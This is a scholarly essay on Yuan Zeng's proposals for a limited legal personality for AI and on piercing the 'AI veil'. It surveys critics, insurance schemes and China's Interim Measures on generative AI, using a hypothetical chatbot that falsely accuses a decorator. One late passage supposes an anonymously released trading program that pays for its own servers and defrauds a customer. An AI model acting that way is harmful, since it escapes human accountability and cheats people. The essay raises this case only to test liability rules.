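# Yuan Zeng on whether generative AI can bear legal liability

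## Legal personality in Chinese law and Yuan Zeng's earlier papers

Yuan Zeng (袁曾, born in 1988) is a Chinese legal scholar who studies whether artificial intelligence (AI) can be a subject of law and who should pay when an AI system does harm. The author note to Yuan (2024), *生成式人工智能治理的法律回应*, an article on governing generative AI, lists him as an associate researcher at Shanghai University Law School specializing in digital law and international law. His earlier work was in civil, commercial and maritime law.

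In 2023 Yuan Zeng published 生成式人工智能的责任能力研究 ("A Study of the Liability Capacity of Generative AI"), in which he asks whether systems such as ChatGPT can bear legal liability for the harm they cause. He had already argued in two papers written before ChatGPT, in 2017 and 2020, that the law should give AI a limited form of legal personality. Those earlier papers rely on a few civil-law concepts that Chinese lawyers distinguish but that are often conflated in everyday English.

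### Persons, capacities and assets

Legal personality (法律人格) is the status of being a subject of law, able to hold rights and owe duties. Anything without it is an object. In *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思*, the legal theorist Feng Jie (2019) illustrates the difference with a cat. The cat's owner can claim compensation if someone injures it, or can give it to a friend, but the legal relationship is always between the people. Chinese civil law has no rule for AI. It recognises three kinds of person, as Yang and Zhang note in *论人工智能的拟制法律人格*: natural persons (human beings), legal persons such as companies, and unincorporated organisations such as partnerships.

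According to Feng, capacity for rights (权利能力) is another name for the same status. Someone who has it can own a flat or be owed a debt. Capacity for civil acts (行为能力) is the ability to change one's legal position by one's own conduct, such as by signing a contract. Liability capacity (责任能力) is a legal subject's ability to answer in law for its own acts.

An ordinary adult has all of these. She can own a car and sell it, and if she carelessly hits a cyclist with it, she owes the damages herself and may go to prison. A six-year-old can inherit the same car, so the child is also a legal person. But under China's Civil Code, a child under eight has no capacity for civil acts, so a guardian would have to sell the car. From eight to adulthood, a child has limited capacity and can make only contracts that suit their age and understanding. When a child injures someone, the guardian is liable, although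 the compensation comes first out of any property the child owns. An entity can therefore be a legal person while someone else bears its liability. This is one reason the article *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* proposes giving AI the older child's limited capacity, with humans as guardians.

A company can own things and make contracts, but only because human beings act for it. When a director does something that the company's charter provides for, the law counts it as the company's own act, which Feng calls attribution (归入). The company answers for that act only with its property, since it can't be imprisoned. Chinese criminal law therefore punishes a corporate crime by fining the company and imposing personal penalties on the managers responsible. Feng concludes that a company's liability capacity is narrower than a human being's.

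A company has its own property because company law separates it from the shareholders' property. Feng describes three effects of this separation. Shareholders' personal creditors cannot claim the company's assets ahead of the company's own creditors, shareholders cannot withdraw their money when the business gets into trouble, and they normally lose no more than they put in. If a food company poisons a customer, a court can therefore enforce a judgment against the company's bank account, factory and perhaps some trademarks.

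A chatbot owns nothing. The subscription fees go to the provider, the servers belong to the provider or a cloud company, and a court that ordered the chatbot itself to pay would find nothing to seize. But this lack of property cannot by itself be the reason for refusing the chatbot legal personality, because it is partly a result of not having legal personality. A company also owned nothing until the law allowed it to own things and shareholders put money in. The harder question is whose money would go into the chatbot's account.

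### The 2017 article

Yuan first set out his position in 人工智能有限法律人格审视 ("An Examination of the Limited Legal Personality of AI"), published in *Oriental Law* (东方法学), 2017, issue 5. The subject was in the news that year. In February the European Parliament suggested an "electronic personality" for autonomous robots, and in October Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to a robot named Sophia.

According to Sun's (2018) summary in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析*, Yuan argues that AI has an independent and autonomous capacity to act, so it qualifies to hold rights and bear duties and should have legal personality. But Yuan also holds that AI has only a limited ability to bear the consequences of its actions, so it needs special legal rules and its own arrangement of tort liability (liability for wrongful harm outside a contract). Yuan calls AI's legal personality limited because of these special rules.

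His practical proposals address the gap between what AI can do and what it can pay for. In Sun's summary, Yuan wants clear rules for attributing liability for what AI does, compulsory liability insurance, supervision that puts people first, and quicker work on an "AI Development Act", so that AI develops within a range that people can control. The comparison with companies had already appeared in 2017. Sun cites Yuan's article for the argument by Gabriel Hallevy, a criminal-law scholar, that criminal law could treat an AI system much as it treats a corporation.

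The word "limited" is imprecise here, as other scholars quickly pointed out. Yang and Zhang, in an early version of their paper that Sun also summarises, objected that it describes how much personality AI has but not what kind. They argued that because AI is a human creation, the law should give it a separate, lower-ranking personality rather than a reduced version of human capacity. Feng objected more fundamentally that an entity either is a legal subject or is not, and that the number of its rights is a later question. Feng therefore counts Yuan among the scholars who accept AI as a legal subject.

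This dispute is partly about labels, because Chinese law already contains a status limited by purpose. *Approaches for Dealing with the Natural Person in the Chinese Legal System* traces how judges struggled, without rules, over claims concerning the unborn and the dead until legislators began to respond. Under the Civil Code, a foetus now counts as having capacity for rights where an inheritance or a gift is at stake, but if it is stillborn, the law treats that capacity as never having existed. The inheritance is the same whether one calls the foetus a full person with few rights or a partial person. A limited personality for AI is therefore at least coherent. Yuan needs to state the purposes for which AI would hold it, and Sun's summary ties the limit to liability more than to any list of rights.

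### The 2020 paper and the AI veil

Yuan (2020) returned to the subject in *基于功能性视角的人工智能法律人格再审视* ("Revisiting the Legal Personality of AI from the Functional Perspective"), which he submitted in October 2018 and published in January 2020. He gives his argument step by step in the abstract.

He begins with questions that the large-scale use of AI has already raised: who bears tort liability, what capacity for rights AI has, and who owns the intellectual property in what it makes. He says that to answer them, the law must settle whether AI has legal personality and, if so, what kind. He then surveys existing theories that deny AI personality, affirm it, or grant it in part, and rejects outright denial and outright recognition, arguing that neither fits practical needs.

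Yuan looks at how legal personality has widened over time and how the law came to create artificial persons such as companies. He concludes that recognising personality is a functional arrangement that meets a practical need. He therefore proposes that the law recognise AI as a person within limits and adopt "piercing the AI veil" (穿透人工智能面纱) as the primary principle for attributing liability. He also calls for wider adjustments across the legal system so that the technology and society develop well together.

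Yuan's reason for giving AI legal personality has changed since 2017. In Sun's summary of the earlier article, AI deserves personality because it acts autonomously. In the 2020 abstract, the reason is what the law needs. This is the better argument, since it does not depend on showing that a machine has anything like a will. It is also easier to test, because a claim about need can turn out to be false.

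The veil comes from company law. Wang and Wang (2022), in *人工智能体私法人格制度构设*, describe a company's personality as a veil between the company and its members that stops creditors from claiming directly against the members. If a court lifts the veil, creditors can make that direct claim. Suppose a building firm owes a customer RMB 3 million and has only RMB 1 million left. Normally the customer loses the other RMB 2 million. But if the customer can show that the firm's owner emptied its account to escape the debt, the court can make the owner pay the rest. Chinese company law permits this where a shareholder abuses the company's separate status or limited liability to evade debts and seriously harms its creditors.

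In Yuan's version, the AI system takes the place of the company, and the people responsible for it take the place of the shareholders. The journal's English abstract renders the phrase as a doctrine that can "unveil the mysteries of AI liability", which loses the allusion to company law. The analogy doesn't settle who the responsible people are or what they must have done before a court can hold them liable. A company has a register of shareholders, whereas an AI system may have a developer who trained the model, a provider who offers it to the public and a user who typed the request.

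A bigger difference is that courts pierce the corporate veil only in exceptional cases, while Yuan makes piercing the primary principle. This protects victims well, because they can hold the humans behind the AI system liable. It also prevents developers from hiding behind a machine with no money, which is the most obvious danger in giving machines personality. But if courts routinely pierce the veil, it does not shield anyone. According to Feng, the main reason lawmakers gave companies a separate personality, beyond convenience of thought, was to mark out and limit liability. Yuan's rule removes that reason, so he needs another one for giving AI systems personality.

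### Does the law need the status?

The historical step in Yuan's argument is sound. Slaves were, as Feng points out, human beings with wills of their own, but slave-owning legal systems denied them legal personality. Modern systems grant it to companies, which have no will apart from their members'. Lawmakers decide who counts as a legal person, and they could decide that some AI systems do.

Their ability to do so is no evidence that they should. The functional argument for giving companies legal personality is that it benefits investors, who risk only their stake, and creditors, who know which assets stand behind a debt. Anyone making that argument for AI also has to say who benefits. The legal scholar Zheng Ge, whose view Sun reports, thinks that nobody can. In Zheng's view, a human being pays in the end however a robot "bears" liability, even if the law calls it an electronic person,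 so the robot's personality is superfluous.

Feng develops the same objection by asking where the money for compensation could come from. If it comes from the owner, from the producer because the design was defective, or from the user who misused the machine, the robot is simply their tool. Those people could instead set up a compensation fund and limit victims' claims to the money in it, but then the fund is the legal person and the robot need not be one. The law could also require insurance, as it does for cars, and spread the loss across everyone who pays premiums, or it could combine insurance with a fund. Yuan himself proposed insurance in 2017, which counts against his argument here, because China has compulsory motor vehicle insurance without making cars legal persons.

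Yuan could reply that a victim of an AI system may be unable to tell whether the developer, the provider or the user caused the harm, and that having a single defendant would spare the victim that inquiry. Yuan could also reply that in some cases none of the three may be at fault. Both difficulties are real, but a statute can deal with them without creating a new kind of legal person. It can name one of the three as the party to sue, and it can drop the requirement of fault.

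Yuan's case is stronger outside liability. His 2020 abstract also mentions intellectual property, and its keywords include smart contracts, which are agreements that software carries out automatically. Zheng's objection is about who pays, so it doesn't apply to who owns a poem that no human wrote. Sun, who is more cautious than Yuan about personality in general, expects that autonomous robots may first become legal subjects for particular rights such as copyright, with the public in effect receiving the benefit. But the law can also give the poem to the user or to nobody, so even copyright doesn't make legal personality necessary. Li, Bai and Xiong (2025), in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*, complain that most of the debate weighs functions against technical reality and neglects what it is to be a subject, but on Yuan's 2020 premises the functions are what matter.

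A limited personality could be useful for liability if the AI system had money of its own. Wang and Wang propose something close to this: registering AI systems as "technical persons" (技术人) that hold property contributed by an owner or manager, with no fixed minimum. The system would pay its debts from that property first, and the owner or manager would be liable for the shortfall. If the property were also protected from the owner's other creditors, as a company's property is, a victim would still have something to claim against when the owner went bankrupt. This would benefit victims, although an insurance policy would provide the same benefit.

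Wang and Wang add, however, that the legislature might cap the owner's additional liability, in fairness to the owner. The victim would then bear any loss above the cap. Feng imagines a pet owner who sets aside a sum as the animal's "own" property and, when the animal bites a passer-by, offers compensation only up to that sum. The owner of a commercial AI system will often be a company whose shareholders already have limited liability, so a cap would give them a second layer of protection at the victim's expense.

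## The 2023 article on the liability capacity of generative AI

In the 2023 article Yuan turned from AI in general to generative AI, and from legal personality to liability capacity. An entity can have legal personality without liability capacity, as a young child with a guardian does, so an AI system could have a limited legal personality and little or no liability capacity. It could not have liability capacity without legal personality on the usual Chinese definitions, because only a legal subject can answer for its own acts.

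In earlier papers, Yuan had accepted a limited personality for AI, so he could not deny it liability capacity merely because it is an object. By Sun's account, he had also argued in 2017 that AI has only a limited ability to bear the consequences of its actions, which rules out full capacity. Unless he gave up one of these views, his 2023 article should have concluded that AI has partial capacity at most, with humans liable for the rest.

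This is an inference from the earlier papers, and later work does little to confirm it. Yuan doesn't restate his 2023 conclusion in the abstract of his 2024 paper on governing generative AI. Li, Bai and Xiong, who criticise his position, cite only the 2017 and 2020 papers. They apply both papers to generative AI, although Yuan wrote the papers before ChatGPT existed.

### A tool that can act

The 2024 paper went online in November 2023, so its abstract is good evidence of how Yuan saw the technology that year. Yuan calls generative AI a production tool that already has humanlike abilities to reason and act. He argues that it has caused new problems in intellectual property, criminal law and data use that existing law does not adequately cover.

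Zeng's term for the ability to act, 行为能力, is also the Civil Code's term for capacity for civil acts. The journal's English version translates it as "behavioral ability", which is the everyday sense. A chatbot can act in that sense because it can draft a contract or write a defamatory paragraph. To act in the legal sense, it would have to be able to change its own legal position, and a tool has none. The difference matters for liability because observing what ChatGPT can do establishes only the everyday ability.

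Other scholars also conflated the two senses at the time. One was Fu Shuju, a doctoral student in international law, in *生成式人工智能视域下的人权* (2023), an article on generative AI and human rights. Fu argues that generative AI thinks far better than a person with no capacity for civil acts, has reached the level of someone with limited capacity, and is even approaching full capacity. But she argues that ChatGPT has no moral sense, so it cannot recognise a moral or legal risk, let alone answer for one. She proposes limited personality, with rules modelled on the guardianship of minors.

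Fu in effect applies two tests, one for intelligence and one for moral judgement, and ChatGPT passes only the first. The second is much closer to what liability capacity means. The first also fits badly with the rules she borrows. The Civil Code limits a ten-year-old's capacity largely to protect the child from bad bargains, but a chatbot has no savings to protect. Without that purpose, guardianship is only a rule that somebody else pays, which Yuan already had in piercing the AI veil.

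### A false accusation, worked through

Yuan's earlier proposals included two measures to go with piercing. According to Li, Bai and Xiong, the limited personality of the 2017 article works through registration and compulsory insurance, which are meant to prevent cases in which nobody is liable. A register of AI systems could list the developer and the provider, much as a company's register lists its shareholders, but it would be less useful for finding a user who typed one harmful request.

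An invented case, based on the 2017 and 2020 proposals, shows how much these devices can do, though Yuan's 2023 allocation of liability may differ. Suppose a property manager asks a chatbot about Ms Lin, a decorator, and the chatbot falsely replies that a court convicted her of fraud. The manager cancels her contract, and she loses 100,000 yuan.

Piercing lets Ms Lin claim against the people behind the chatbot. Suppose the register names the provider, whose compulsory policy covers 60,000 yuan per claim. If the provider is liable, the insurer pays 60,000 and the provider pays the other 40,000. Ms Lin recovers everything, but she would recover the same sum if the chatbot were an object and the law required its provider to insure it.

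The case becomes harder if the provider had tested the system and promptly corrected errors when people complained, and nobody had complained about this one. Under fault liability, the provider would probably owe nothing because it had been careful, and Ms Lin would bear the whole loss. Under no-fault liability, the provider and its insurer would still owe 100,000 yuan. Piercing gives a court no way to choose between these results.

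It also doesn't divide the loss among the developer, the provider and the user. The provider may have licensed the model from a developer whose training data confused Ms Lin with someone else. Or a rival decorator may have told the chatbot to invent the conviction and then posted the answer online. The rival would then be the obvious defendant, and making the provider pay first would need a separate justification, perhaps that it can insure more cheaply or that victims can find it more easily. A usable scheme would have to set out each party's duty, standard of liability and any exemptions, because those details would decide most real disputes, whatever status the AI system had.

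Li, Bai and Xiong fear that legal status for AI would make it easier to escape liability, by giving producers and users a lawful way to pass it on to the machine. They describe accidents in which the operator blames the machine and the manufacturer invokes technical exemptions, leaving the victim stuck between them. Their argument is strong against an AI personality that protects the people behind it, but weaker against Yuan, whose piercing rule removes that protection. Li, Bai and Xiong do not discuss that rule. They would instead use shared or strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the people who create or use the system. In Ms Lin's case, that could lead to much the same judgment as piercing.

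### The draft rules and the 2024 paper

China published a draft of the Interim Measures in April 2023 and the final text in July. Yuan's article probably appeared in the third issue of *Oriental Law* for 2023. The journal comes out every two months, so that issue would have preceded the final text. A footnote in *通用人工智能视野下著作权法的逻辑回归* (2023), an article on AI and copyright in the fifth issue, cites the final version.

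Fu submitted her article on 25 March, before the draft came out, and still mentioned the draft in the version published in May. Yuan may have been able to do the same, but the dates alone are not enough to establish that he did. If the third-issue date is right, any comment he made on the rules was about a draft that the government later revised.

The 2024 paper went online three months after the Interim Measures took effect. In the abstract, Yuan complains that AI governance focuses too much on regulating algorithms and neglects to build up the overall duties of those responsible. As a result, he thinks, legal theory lags behind the technology and offers little help with practical problems. He wants legal researchers to anticipate developments and produce a structured framework.

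A rule about algorithms might require the provider to test its model before launch or to explain how it works. Such a rule could make the false accusation against Ms Lin less likely, but it would not establish who has to remove the accusation and how quickly, or who owes her the 100,000 yuan.

The complaint would be too broad as a description of the Interim Measures, though, because they put duties directly on providers. It is more persuasive if it means that those duties are piecemeal, which fits Yuan's emphasis on "overall" duties. Yuan also wants good rules to give China an advantage in industrial development. That aim could conflict with generous compensation, since every extra duty burdens the provider, and he does not say in general terms how much burden is acceptable.

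Yuan also argues in the article that private technology capital is becoming the real holder of power in digital space. Legal personality appears in neither the abstract nor the keywords. This doesn't prove that he abandoned the idea, because a paper on governance need not repeat an older theory, and AI could be a production tool and still have a limited personality. Li, Bai and Xiong read the 2020 paper as granting AI an "instrumental" personality, and companies have legal personality even though they are also instruments of the people who set them up. But if technology companies hold the power, that is a reason to impose duties on the companies themselves, which doesn't require making the AI system a person first.

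Later in 2024, Yuan returned to the concern with corporate power in *智能技术变革下教育的系统性风险及其法律规制*, a paper on AI in education. He argues that AI has narrowed the knowledge gap between teachers and students but has not removed inequalities in educational resources. He warns that power over education may shift to technology capital, and he calls for wider supervision of AI in education and standards for its use. These measures would control how people deploy the technology before anyone had a claim for damages.

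## Other scholars' arguments for and against AI as a legal subject

Yuan's 2020 case for limited personality is about what the law needs. Most of his critics, and several scholars who agree with him, argue instead about what AI is, such as whether it has a will or could have dignity. These two kinds of argument often don't answer each other. Showing that a chatbot has no will does not refute someone who thinks legal personality is a convenience, and even if a chatbot had a will, the law might still have no use for it as a person.

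### Will and guardianship

Feng makes the most careful argument from the nature of AI. Feng argues that a legal subject must meet two conditions. The factual condition is a capacity of will. Someone with a right must be able to ask what others have to do for her and choose whether to insist on it. Someone with a duty must be able to ask what she has to do for others, consider the consequences of not doing it, and adjust her conduct. The normative condition is a legal qualification, which lawmakers grant or withhold for reasons of policy. Will is therefore necessary but not sufficient, since slaves had will but were denied the legal qualification.

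Feng argues that machines do not meet the factual condition because they do not understand "ought". A chimpanzee that gets hit for snatching another's banana will stop snatching, but it has learned only that snatching leads to a beating. Feng thinks a learning machine is in the same position. Software that assists judges can match a new case to old ones and report their outcomes, but it does not understand why like cases should be treated alike.

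This position is harder to maintain now than it was in 2019, because a chatbot can explain why like cases should be treated alike and apply the principle to a case nobody has given it before. Feng could answer that the chatbot is only recombining human explanations, but by that reasoning nothing a machine did would ever count as passing the test.

A bigger difficulty is that some human beings also fail this test. The civil-law scholar Shi Guanbin (2019) makes this point in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the Civil Subject Status of AI") against critics who demand humanlike mental qualities of AI. Shi argues that legal systems everywhere treat people with no capacity for civil acts as legal subjects, although it is hard to find those qualities in a newborn, for example. Feng offers a partial answer. The law attributes a representative's acts to a person who cannot act, much as it attributes a director's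 acts to the company, so the parents' will in effect counts as the baby's. Feng says no human represents a robot in this way, because the robot acts by itself.

Lawmakers could create such a relation, however, and Sun Na (2024) proposes something like it in *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考*, the guardianship article mentioned earlier. The law would treat an AI system as a person with limited capacity for civil acts, like a child aged eight or over, and the rules on guardians and wards would govern its dealings with others. In the abstract, Sun Na rejects several existing theories as incoherent, including a "limitation theory" (限制说) that seems to cover Yuan's position. But Sun Na's proposal also gives AI a limited form of personhood, and the practical difference from Yuan's is that it borrows an existing body of rules.

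Those rules could cost victims money. Under Article 1188 of the Civil Code, a court may reduce a guardian's liability if the guardian has carried out the duties of guardianship. If the provider were the guardian of the chatbot that invented Ms Lin's fraud conviction, and had supervised it carefully, the court could award her less than the 100,000 yuan she lost, and the chatbot would have no money to make up the difference. Leniency makes more sense for a parent, who can't keep a child away from other people, than for a company that sells subscriptions to its chatbot.

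Sun Na's reasons for recognising AI as a legal subject are also about what AI is. They include its distinctive thinking and understanding, and the growth of models towards the scale of the human brain, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Size is weak evidence for legal status, because an elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, and Chinese law still treats elephants as objects.

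### Criminal liability

The criminal-law scholar Liu Xianquan (2024) argues in *生成式人工智能的发展与刑事责任能力的生成* ("The Development of Generative AI and the Emergence of Criminal Liability Capacity") that generative AI could acquire criminal liability capacity, which in Chinese law is the ability to recognise what one is doing and to control it. Liu accepts that ChatGPT is still "weak" AI, but rejects the argument that AI can never be criminally liable because it isn't human, isn't alive, has no human brain, or can't undergo the punishments now in the criminal code.

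The argument is right so far, since companies can commit crimes under Chinese law without being alive or having brains, and a legislature can create new punishments. The positive half is weaker. Liu suggests that generative AI, like human beings, may be subject both to natural causes and to the moral law, and infers that it may have free will. But in Kant's philosophy, from which these terms come, only a free being is subject to the moral law in this sense, so the premise already assumes the conclusion.

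In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a Qualified Subject of Criminal Liability?"), Ye Liangfang argues that a machine could never have a human mind. One of Ye's reasons, that AI is capable only in single domains, is out of date because general-purpose chatbots write poems, solve calculus problems and draft contracts. Ye also argues that consciousness can neither arise in a machine nor be put into one, a claim that is much harder to test.

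Ye's remaining argument, which is the best, is that punishment does not suit a machine because it cannot enjoy a crime or suffer for it. Li, Bai and Xiong argue that one could call deleting a program the death penalty and restricting its operation imprisonment, but neither would make the system reflect on what it had done or console the victim. Feng, who explicitly rejects an earlier version of Liu's position, adds that punishment is supposed to educate and deter, which requires an offender who can think "I was wrong".

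A defender of AI liability can reply that a company also feels nothing when a court fines it, a comparison Yuan took from Hallevy in 2017. Feng answers that a corporate fine really falls on the people behind the company. Deleting a chatbot would also hurt its provider, who would lose a product and might become more careful. But if the punishment works by hurting the provider, the state can fine the provider directly. Criminal liability is therefore a poor reason for giving AI legal personality, and it would do little to compensate victims, which was Yuan's original concern.

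### How the law makes artificial persons

In the abstract of *生成式人工智能客体属性的挑战与回应* ("Challenge and Response for Generative AI's Objective Attributes"), Li Sen (2024) objects to theories that admit AI as a "limited" or "inanimate" subject. Li argues that these theories overlook both the external origin of AI's intelligence and the law's particular way of producing artificial persons. The abstract does not name Yuan, but he proposes a limited subject.

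Feng's account of companies suggests how they differ from robots. A company is a group of human beings, so its rights are its members' collective rights, and its debts fall on property they hold in common. The people who build a robot are not its members. Lawmakers give people a new way to hold property and act together when they recognise a company, but not when they recognise a robot.

Even some defenders of limited personality reject the comparison with companies. Fu does so because a company is run by human beings and expresses their will, whereas generative AI is at bottom an algorithm. She bases limited personality on AI's resemblance to human intelligence instead. Yuan would find it harder to drop the comparison, because he takes his rule of piercing the AI veil from company law.

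The objection is weaker than it seems, though, because Chinese law already has legal persons without members. Under the Civil Code, a charitable foundation is a legal person formed from donors' property. It has no shareholders, but it must have a human decision-making body. An artificial person therefore needs human beings to run it, but they need not be its members. Li, Bai and Xiong come close to saying this themselves. They require, at minimum, that human beings be present, and they direct the objection at fully automated AI that exists independently of people.

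An AI system with a human supervisor could meet that requirement. The 2024 article *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* ("Further Exploration of the Subject Status of AI as a Legal Fiction") defends AI personality along these lines. Like the critics, it assumes that legal persons exist to serve human interests, and it argues that an artificial AI person would promote efficiency and order. Its scheme would include rules for creating and dissolving AI persons, for their supervisors and property, and for liability. *Beyond Personhood* supports the historical part of this argument, and of Yuan's. It traces legal personality from the Roman *persona ficta* (fictitious person) through companies and trusts to environmental entities, and finds that this status has served practical purposes of governance rather than reflecting moral agency.

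So lawmakers could create an AI person the way they create other artificial persons. But that person would depend mainly on its supervisor and property rather than on the AI, just as a hospital foundation may own a scanner but is distinct from it. The 2024 article goes further and calls AI personality the only workable solution, although provider liability backed by insurance is an alternative.

### Dignity

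Li, Bai and Xiong object to Yuan's phrase "limited personality". They start from Kant's distinction between things, such as tools, which have value only as means, and rational beings, which are ends in themselves. Rational beings have dignity because they can give themselves moral laws and obey them, and "person" means such a being. On this view, a "limited" or "instrumental" personality is a contradiction in terms, and using the phrase undermines what is special about human beings.

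Shi had already answered a similar argument by pointing out that modern civil law long ago separated the legal person from the human being, and that people have since used companies as instruments for making money without human beings losing status. Yuan's view that personality is a functional arrangement leads to the same reply. Li, Bai and Xiong accept most of this reply. They say that a human being's personality comes from reason and free will, whereas a company's is a legislative technique that lawmakers can grant and take away. If the law can grant a company personality without attributing dignity to it, it can do the same for a chatbot. The public might still misunderstand the word, but lawmakers could address that by choosing a different one.

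Li, Bai and Xiong also hold that even a self-aware AI would lack dignity, because people would have made it as a tool. This conflicts with the passage they quote from Kant, in which he ascribes absolute value to human beings and to all rational beings, whatever their origin. If an AI system really could give itself moral laws and obey them, being built by a company to answer customer complaints would not settle its moral status, just as slave owners did not settle the moral status of the people they used as tools.

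### Insurance and the question of need

Shi's article is a hard test of Yuan's position because the two agree on so much. Shi lists Yuan's 2017 article among the works that would give AI only a limited personality, and agrees that any AI personality would have to be limited. Shi also sees no theoretical obstacle to recognizing such a personality, and thinks the decision should depend on whether it benefits humans.

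The article proposes that a robot be both an object, which its owner fully owns, and a legal subject that is liable for the harm it does. Compulsory insurance would give the robot its first assets, as registered capital does for a company. The owner would hold whatever the robot earned, but those earnings would also be available to pay victims. To protect investors, the insurance would pay first. After a payout, the owner could insure the robot again, but if insurers refused, the robot would have to stop taking part in civil activities. An owner who let it continue uninsured would be jointly liable for everything it did.

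Suppose a delivery robot insured for 1 million yuan has earned 200,000 and injures a pedestrian, whose losses come to 1.5 million. The insurer pays 1 million and the robot's earnings pay another 200,000. Since Shi makes the owner jointly liable only for uninsured robots, the pedestrian would apparently lose the other 300,000. The loss could be larger, because Shi also allows the owner to dispose of the robot's property, and the owner might already have spent the earnings. Yuan's piercing rule would let the pedestrian claim the unpaid amount from the owner in either case.

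The comparison with registered capital is also inexact. A company owns its capital and can spend it on rent, while an insurance policy is an insurer's promise to pay for certain losses. Insurance protects the pedestrian better, since the robot can't use up the policy on running costs. But the insurer can make the same promise to the owner, so this protection doesn't require the robot to hold the policy.

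Shi similarly concludes that recognizing AI as a legal subject is not urgent, because existing law can still deal with the two problems that scholars most often raise. For copyright, the law can treat the AI system as a tool and its output as the work of the person using it. For accidents involving self-driving cars, it can rely on product liability and compulsory insurance, and Shi notes that hardly anyone had proposed legal personality as a solution for such accidents. Shi still wants scholars to develop the theory in case legislators need it later.

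Yuan could reply that Shi wrote before ChatGPT, and that generative AI has created a need that did not exist in 2019. Later work gives this reply limited support. Yang Xianbin (2024) assumes that generative AI is not a civil subject and analyses the provider's liability without needing another defendant. Li, Bai and Xiong add that some companies, including Google and Volvo, have publicly promised to accept full liability for damage their self-driving systems cause. Voluntary promises are a weak guarantee, but a legislature could make them compulsory.

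### What more capable AI could change

More capable systems could weaken Feng's claim that machines do not understand norms, and perhaps strengthen Liu's claim that AI could control its own conduct. Sun Zhanli (not Sun Na) allows for such change in the 2018 paper that summarises Yuan. Sun Zhanli considers autonomous consciousness and the ability to express intent necessary for personality, and expects the law to treat robots first as tools and perhaps eventually as artificial persons. *有限理性存在者* ("Bounded Rational Existence", 2024) argues that robots capable of counterfactual reasoning, roughly working out what would have happened if things had been different, could be subjects at different levels, depending on human dignity and legal need.

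It would be difficult to say when a system had become "strong" AI. Fu already counts ChatGPT as strong, while Liu counts it as weak. Feng defines strong AI as any system that learns its own rules from examples, which would include ChatGPT. A statute that gave legal personality to "strong AI" would leave courts to choose among these meanings.

Greater capability would not refute the arguments from need or settle whether recognition would serve human interests, which is Feng's normative condition. It also does not steadily strengthen the case for personality. Shi thinks that human law could not reach an AI with a truly independent mind, and that trying to legislate for it would be foolish.

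The need for legal personality could change if AI systems began to operate without an identifiable human in charge. Suppose someone anonymously releases a trading program that uses its profits to rent its own servers, and it defrauds a customer. There is no provider to sue or insure, and piercing the AI veil would not reach anyone who could pay. The customer's best hope would be the program's own money. A court might be able to seize that money without treating the program as a legal person, but in this case, at least, legal personality would give the customer a defendant with assets.

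## How Chinese rules and courts assign liability

The Chinese government regulated generative AI without creating a new kind of legal person. The Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, impose duties on organisations and individuals, mostly on the provider.

### What the Interim Measures require

Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that offers generative AI services, including through a programmable interface (API), which lets another company's software use the model. It defines a user as anyone who generates content with such a service. Developers have no category of their own. A company that trains a model and runs a public chatbot on it is a provider because it runs the chatbot, and a company that sells API access can be one too. Under Article 2, the rules don't apply to a laboratory that never offers its model to the public in mainland China.

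Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online information content, a term in Chinese internet regulation for those who make or publish material online. If personal information is involved, the provider is also responsible as a personal-information handler. The provider must sign a service agreement with its registered users that sets out both sides' rights and duties. That agreement could bind the property manager who asked the chatbot about Ms Lin, but not Ms Lin, because she never signed up.

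Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. If it discovers a user breaking the law with the service, it must warn, restrict or cut off the user, keep records and report the matter. Article 15 requires a convenient complaints channel with published response times. A provider would probably learn about Ms Lin's invented conviction through this channel.

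The government had proposed stricter rules in April 2023. The draft, which Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated as *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, said that providers "bear responsibility as the producer of the content generated by the product". One could read this as making a chatbot company responsible for every sentence its chatbot produces, as if an employee had written it. The final text adds "in accordance with law" and refers to online information content, so how far the responsibility extends depends on other legislation.

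The draft also required generated content to be true and accurate, whereas Article 4 of the final text requires effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. The government dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model to stop it repeating prohibited content. It also dropped a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious breaches that no other law covered, and replaced "products" with "services" in most places. The change of wording later mattered in court, although the draft's wording alone would not have made chatbots products under product liability law.

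### Regulatory duties and damages

A provider owes its regulatory duties to the state. Under Article 21, officials enforce them by applying the penalties in laws such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If those laws set no penalty, officials can warn or publicly criticise the provider, order it to correct the breach and, in serious cases, suspend the service. These measures would not repay the 100,000 yuan that Ms Lin lost.

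Ms Lin needs the Civil Code for that, which the Interim Measures do not mention. Article 1165 sets the general rule of fault liability, under which a person who infringes someone's civil rights through fault and causes damage must compensate them. She would have to prove fault, damage and a causal link between the chatbot's answer and the cancelled contract. The Interim Measures do not set a different standard, require insurance or divide the loss among the developer, the provider and the user.

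Both systems matter when a court decides whether the provider was at fault. In *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任*, an article on defamation by generative AI, Tsinghua University law professor Cheng Xiao (2026) argues that breaching a statutory duty meant to keep output accurate and lawful should itself count as negligence. If the provider ignored Ms Lin's complaint, for example, she could rely on Article 14. Complying with the regulations would not fully protect the provider, because a court could still ask whether the provider should have done more.

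Having the accusation removed is easier than obtaining damages. As Cheng points out, a person whose reputation is under attack can demand that the infringement stop without proving fault or damage. A careful provider might therefore have to remove the false claim of a conviction without owing Ms Lin damages.

### Competing standards for providers

Yang Xianbin treats the provider as both a content producer and a platform manager, with a duty of safety that includes reviewing content. A provider that breaches this duty would normally have supplementary liability, meaning it would pay an appropriate part of what the direct wrongdoer cannot pay and could then seek reimbursement. If the provider knew or should have known of the infringement, Yang would make it jointly liable and, in some cases, liable for punitive damages.

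If the rival decorator who had the chatbot invent Ms Lin's conviction could pay only 30,000 of the 100,000 yuan owed to her, a provider with supplementary liability would contribute to the other 70,000. With joint liability, Ms Lin could demand all 100,000 from the provider. However, when a user's unlawful prompt produced the content and the user spread it, Yang would sometimes not let the provider recover money from the user, because the provider should have reviewed both the prompt and the output. That seems too generous to the rival, who could benefit from having typed an unlawful prompt.

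Supplementary liability works less well if the property manager merely asked an honest question. The manager has probably done nothing wrong, so there is no direct wrongdoer whose payment the provider could supplement.

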